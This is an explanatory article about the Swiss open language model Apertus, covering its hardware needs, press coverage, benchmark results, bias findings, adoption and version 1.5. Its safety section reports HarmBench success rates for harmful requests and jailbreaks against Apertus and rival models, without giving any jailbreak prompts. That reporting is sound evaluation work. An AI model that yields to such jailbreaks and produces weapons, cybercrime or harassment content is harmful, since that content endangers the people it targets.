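### What it takes to run Apertus

The developers published the weights in bfloat16, a number format that takes two bytes per parameter. The 8B model therefore needs about 16 GB of memory for its weights, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB. The 70B model needs about 140 GB, so it requires at least two data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each.

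Long conversations take extra memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For each token, the 8B model keeps two sets of numbers in each of its 32 layers. Each set consists of eight groups of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

At the maximum context of 65,536 tokens, this adds up to 8.6 GB. The 70B model has 80 layers and needs 21.5 GB, slightly more than two 80 GB cards have left after loading the weights.

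Users with less memory can quantize the model, or store each parameter less precisely. At four bits per parameter, the weights shrink to about 4 GB for the 8B model and 35 GB for the 70B, usually with some loss of quality. LM Studio is a desktop program that runs language models. Its *Apertus 2509* page recommends at least 12 GB of graphics memory for the 8B model and at least 32 GB for the 70B. Both figures are too low for the original weights, so they apply to quantized versions. Even at four bits, the 70B model doesn't fit in 32 GB, so a user would have to compress it further or keep part of it in the computer's slower main memory.

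Software was a bigger obstacle for home users at first. Apertus worked with version 4.56 or later of Transformers, Hugging Face's programming library, and with vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to serve many users at once. Owners of recent Apple computers could use Apple's MLX. But Winkler found that llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantized models on ordinary PCs, did not yet support Apertus because it lacked support for two unusual parts of the model's design, the xIELU activation function and an extra normalisation step in the attention layers.

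That gap had closed by August 2026, when a text-only conversion of the successor, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, was compatible with llama.cpp. In September 2025, however, it was much easier for an enthusiast with an ordinary Windows PC to use the model on Public AI's website than to run it at home.

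## Press coverage, tests and the dispute over performance

The first English-language reports drew heavily on one article, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, published on launch day by Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation. The US technology site The Verge then cited it via a rival site, Engadget.

Swissinfo invited readers to compare Apertus with ChatGPT in its headline, but explained in the article that the team wasn't trying to compete with American budgets and had built the model for researchers and businesses. Leandro von Werra, head of research at Hugging Face, told Swissinfo that Apertus was "not totally unique" but was a trailblazer because of its scale and the computing power behind it.

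Swiss industry welcomed Apertus but did not commit to using it. The Swiss Bankers Association saw "great long-term potential" in it because banks must obey data protection and secrecy laws, but UBS, the country's largest bank, was already working with OpenAI and Microsoft. Swissmem, which represents engineering companies, said international products might sometimes be the better choice.

The German site heise described Apertus as a contribution to Switzerland's digital sovereignty, but said it was attracting less attention than China's DeepSeek had. Engadget quoted Joshua Tan of Public AI, who called Apertus a model built "for the public interest". In November, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported that the developers saw it as Europe's answer to the American AI giants.

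### Errors in the coverage

University researchers and CSCS designed, trained and released Apertus with public money. Engadget called it "a product of the Swiss government" but explained their role later in the same article.

Elissa Welle's article for The Verge, *Switzerland releases its own AI model trained on public data*, also ran under a second headline, preserved in Ground News' *Switzerland Releases an Open-Weight AI Model*. That headline wrongly called Apertus "open-weight", although the article's text said "open-source". The error matters because Apertus was news mainly for being more open than an open-weight model. The Verge also put the launch on Monday instead of Tuesday, and reported the developers as saying that the data came only from websites that allowed scrapers, but they had checked only the largest websites for crawler blocks.

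The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model focused on transparency* correctly explained the difference between "fully open" and "open-weight" and was unusual in reporting the model's weaker test results. But The Decoder also wrote that the developers had filtered out copyrighted material, although much of the web text that passed the filters is still under copyright.

Swissinfo and The Verge both described Apertus as comparable to Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Heise attributed this comparison to the developers, whose published scores only partly support it.

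### The base models' scores

In the technical report, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS compared the base models with others on six tests of general language understanding. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the testing software calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible answer and took the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the larger Apertus model and for OLMo2-32B, a fully open model with fewer than half as many parameters.

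| Test | What the model has to choose | Apertus-70B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | The answer to a school science question | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 73.3 | 78.6 |
| PIQA | The better way to do a practical task | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in many languages | 45.3 | 42.9 |
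| XCOPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event, in many languages | 69.8 | 60.1 |
| Average | | 67.5 | 67.7 |

OLMo2 scored higher on the first four tests and Apertus on the two multilingual ones, so the near-tie depends on how many tests of each kind are included in the average. Among the open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 69.8. Random guessing would average about 39. Apertus-70B had the highest XCOPA score of any model in the comparison, including the open-weight ones.

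The smaller model, Apertus-8B, did better against its peers, averaging 65.8 to Llama 3.1 8B's 65.4 and OLMo2-7B's 64.0. It was only 1.7 points behind Apertus-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and cost far more to train. The developers acknowledged that the gap between their two sizes was smaller than in other model families.

The large models differed more on tests of factual knowledge. Apertus-70B averaged 58.9, well below Llama 3.1 70B at 66.7 and Qwen2.5-72B at 72.5, and also below OLMo2-32B at 62.0. It did better than OLMo2-32B on INCLUDE, a set of questions in 44 languages about particular regions, scoring 57.0 to OLMo2-32B's 50.6. The developers wrote that both Apertus models also surpassed every other fully open model on a second version of INCLUDE, with 45 more languages, but their own table shows the 8B model behind OLMo2-32B, 37.3 to 37.5.

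### The instruct models and the claim to lead

Most people who try a language model use an instruct version, and here the larger Apertus model was clearly behind:

| Average score | Apertus-70B | OLMo2-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
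| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Tests held back during development | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 |

The last row is a useful check because the developers didn't look at those tests while making decisions about the model, and so couldn't have tuned it to them, even by accident.

In mathematics and code, even SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 58.5, higher than Apertus-70B. The developers attributed this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an extra training stage that most rival models had gone through and Apertus had not yet. In this stage, a program checks each answer, for example by running the code or comparing a number with the correct solution, and the model is rewarded for answers that pass. The developers' limits on training data may also have reduced its performance somewhat.

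Apertus was also weak on long documents. The RULER benchmark tests whether a model can find and combine information scattered through a long text. At about 32,000 tokens, half of Apertus's advertised maximum, Apertus-70B-Instruct scored 81.9 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.7.

The developers nevertheless called Apertus "the leading fully open LLM today". It led in size, in the number of training languages and on several multilingual tests. But the general claim doesn't fit the developers' own results, in which the instruct version of OLMo2-32B beat Apertus-70B in four of the five areas above.

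The claim became harder to defend in November 2025, when the Allen Institute for AI released its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the new 32B base model outperformed Apertus-70B. Each team chose the tests for its own comparison, and a team that cares most about languages will choose different tests from one that cares most about code.

### Safety tests

The developers also tested how the instruct models handled harmful requests. They used HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment, and measured the percentage that produced harmful output. With Apertus-70B, 10.3 per cent of direct requests succeeded, as did 36.2 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Llama 3.3 70B did worse, at 24.7 and 41.6 per cent, while EuroLLM-22B, a fully open European model, did better, at 5.3 and 8.5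 per cent.

The developers chose not to work on jailbreak resistance. They argued that users can train such protections away and that whoever runs the model should add filters around it. This makes sense for a company with a safety team, but it leaves more work for a small organisation that simply installs the model.

Safety training often works less well outside English. To check for this, the developers used LinguaSafe, a set of harmful prompts in 12 languages, and weighted the failures by severity. For crime, the 70B model's scores ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with English at 39.1 (lower is better). Apertus was about as safe in these languages as in English. But the post-training data covers 149 languages, and most of them had no safety test.

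The team also tested the model by hand with dangerous prompts about chemical and biological weapons, medical disinformation, claims about private individuals and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release.

The developers warned in their advisory that the Apertus models could still invent facts, produce toxic text or break down in the middle of an answer. They recommended deploying the models only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing", meaning that users should first adapt a model to a particular job and test it on that job.

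### A hands-on test

Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg who specialises in automated text analysis, tried the 70B model for heise. He left out the 8B model because its answers were always very short.

He first asked about heise's own publishing house. Apertus correctly named several of its magazines and websites but got the founding date wrong, an error he had seen in many models. The other details were a mix of right and wrong. Apertus also counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. Language models often fail at this because they process tokens instead of single letters.

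Apertus did much better on a question in French about searching a list. Its explanation was excellent and its Python program worked, although the spacing around punctuation was sometimes odd.

The results in small Alpine languages were uneven. Apertus replied in Friulian to a Friulian sentence. When given a Ladin sentence about edible algae, it began sensibly but then kept repeating the same few statements about their cultural and ecological importance. Winkler suspected that the model had been trained on too little Ladin text, and thought that different settings might help.

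When he asked in Romansh for its name, Apertus answered in English that it didn't understand, but it translated a paragraph about heise into Romansh well. The developers' tests also suggest that translation is a strength. Both Apertus models beat Llama 3.3 70B at translating between German and six written varieties of Romansh, as measured by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human one.

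Winkler tried only a few prompts, so his test can't show how often Apertus makes such mistakes. But his impressions agree with the benchmark results, and he concluded that Apertus couldn't catch up with the best models.

### The dispute over what Apertus was for

According to Swissinfo's September 2026 article *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, some users were calling Apertus "unusable" within weeks of the launch and saying it couldn't answer even basic questions correctly.

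Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer science professor at the University of Fribourg who is not an author of the technical report, replied to the critics in the newspaper *La Liberté* in October 2025. Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model* reported his comments in English. He argued that people had mistaken Apertus for a Swiss ChatGPT because several websites had turned it into a chatbot. He described it as a general model that researchers, companies and public authorities would adapt to specific tasks, and called the chatbots "secondary". He conceded that Apertus had less training data and fewer parameters than OpenAI's models, and would therefore be less accurate.

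He was right about the stated purpose, but users who asked Apertus simple questions were also using it in a way its developers had planned for. Chatbots were the first example EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS gave of what others could build with the model, and the launch included instruct models and public chat access. The technical report also includes recommended instructions for running Apertus as a general-purpose chatbot.

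Cudré-Mauroux's argument explains why Apertus lacked web search and other features of a finished product, but not why its scores were weak. Llama and Qwen are also models that others download and adapt, and the developers tested them without any such features. Apertus still scored lower in mathematics, code and reasoning. A company choosing a model to build on would care about that difference.

Calling Apertus "unusable" was still an exaggeration. A model that is poor at trivia can be good at translation, and some of Apertus's most committed users later used it for that.

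### Bias in the answers

In December 2025, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* criticized Apertus for bias in how it described people. When reporters asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner who has three children and loves to cook, it produced a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. Like ChatGPT, it tended to describe women and gay people in emotional terms and men in terms of competence, although it included the caveat that every person is unique.

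Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the training data but had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity in the first version. Bianca Prietl, professor of gender studies at the University of Basel, said such questions should be central from the start and that publishing the training data was not enough.

Two invented characters are weak evidence, because any description has to give the person some age, sex and origin. A better test would repeat each prompt hundreds of times and compare the results with the real workforce.

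The developers had run a broader test, BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. A typical question describes two people near the scene of a theft without identifying the thief, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Apertus-70B scored 67.4 per cent, against 76.6 for OLMo2-32B and 72.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. This supports Swissinfo's finding that Apertus has the usual biases. Researchers can at least search its training text for the source of those biases, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

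### Downloads and users after a year

The developers told the Swiss software company ti&m in an interview that Apertus had been downloaded 2.5 million times, a number that later passed four million. They acknowledged that they couldn't fully track how people used an open model.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because they can overstate or understate it. A company may download the same files every time it starts a new server, and a student may download them and never open them. But a single copy can serve thousands of people, and Hugging Face doesn't count copies that users share elsewhere.

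Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running the model and more than a hundred versions derived from it by others. That is about one known deployment for every 57,000 downloads, though there are probably more deployments that nobody reported to him.

The canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, is one of the clearest successes for Apertus. In March 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative announced that the canton's in-house translation was running on a specially trained version of the model. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and would rather not send them to an outside company. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino AI company that sells services based on Apertus, said his firm often preferred the model for translation between Switzerland's national languages.

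AI Singapore chose Apertus as the basis for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo, who works on SEA-LION, said its researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model. The published data was the deciding factor, as the Apertus team had hoped. According to the EPFL AI Center, the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

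Chatbots also turned out to be more important than Cudré-Mauroux had suggested. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* presents Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot from an international partnership for public AI, as an example of how outside organisations can use Apertus.

The Zurich digital agency Liip decided against using Apertus for clients after trying it in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions from the city's documents. Apertus lagged behind commercial models on faithfulness, Liip's most important criterion, which is whether the documents support every part of an answer. The model was not the only cause of errors. The service gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search software had failed to pick out the most recent source.

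Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its release. His estimate is plausible because Llama 3.1 70B came out in July 2024, over a year before Apertus, and was well ahead of it on factual knowledge.

### What version 1.5 changed

In version 1.5, the developers added support for images and audio and improved the model's reasoning, its ability to follow instructions and its use of tools such as external programs.

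Xu and colleagues report that, on the developers' benchmarks, the new 70B model beat the old one on every test but still trailed the strongest open-weight models in most areas. The 8B model followed instructions better than any other model in its size class, including open-weight ones, but the 7B version of OLMo 3 remained ahead in mathematics and code.

Josef Kruckenberg, who runs Liip's generative AI projects, also found the answers more useful and said the model was more likely to decline a question when it lacked the information. Faithfulness was still too low, and he thought it was too early to plan client work with the model. Binaghi said Apertus still trailed other open-weight models at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out several steps by itself, such as comparing and booking flights.

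The team had lacked feedback from ordinary users, since people who download a model rarely tell its developers what went wrong. In September 2026, the team agreed to work with Proton, a Swiss company that offers the AI assistant Lumo. Users can volunteer feedback, which the researchers will use to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.
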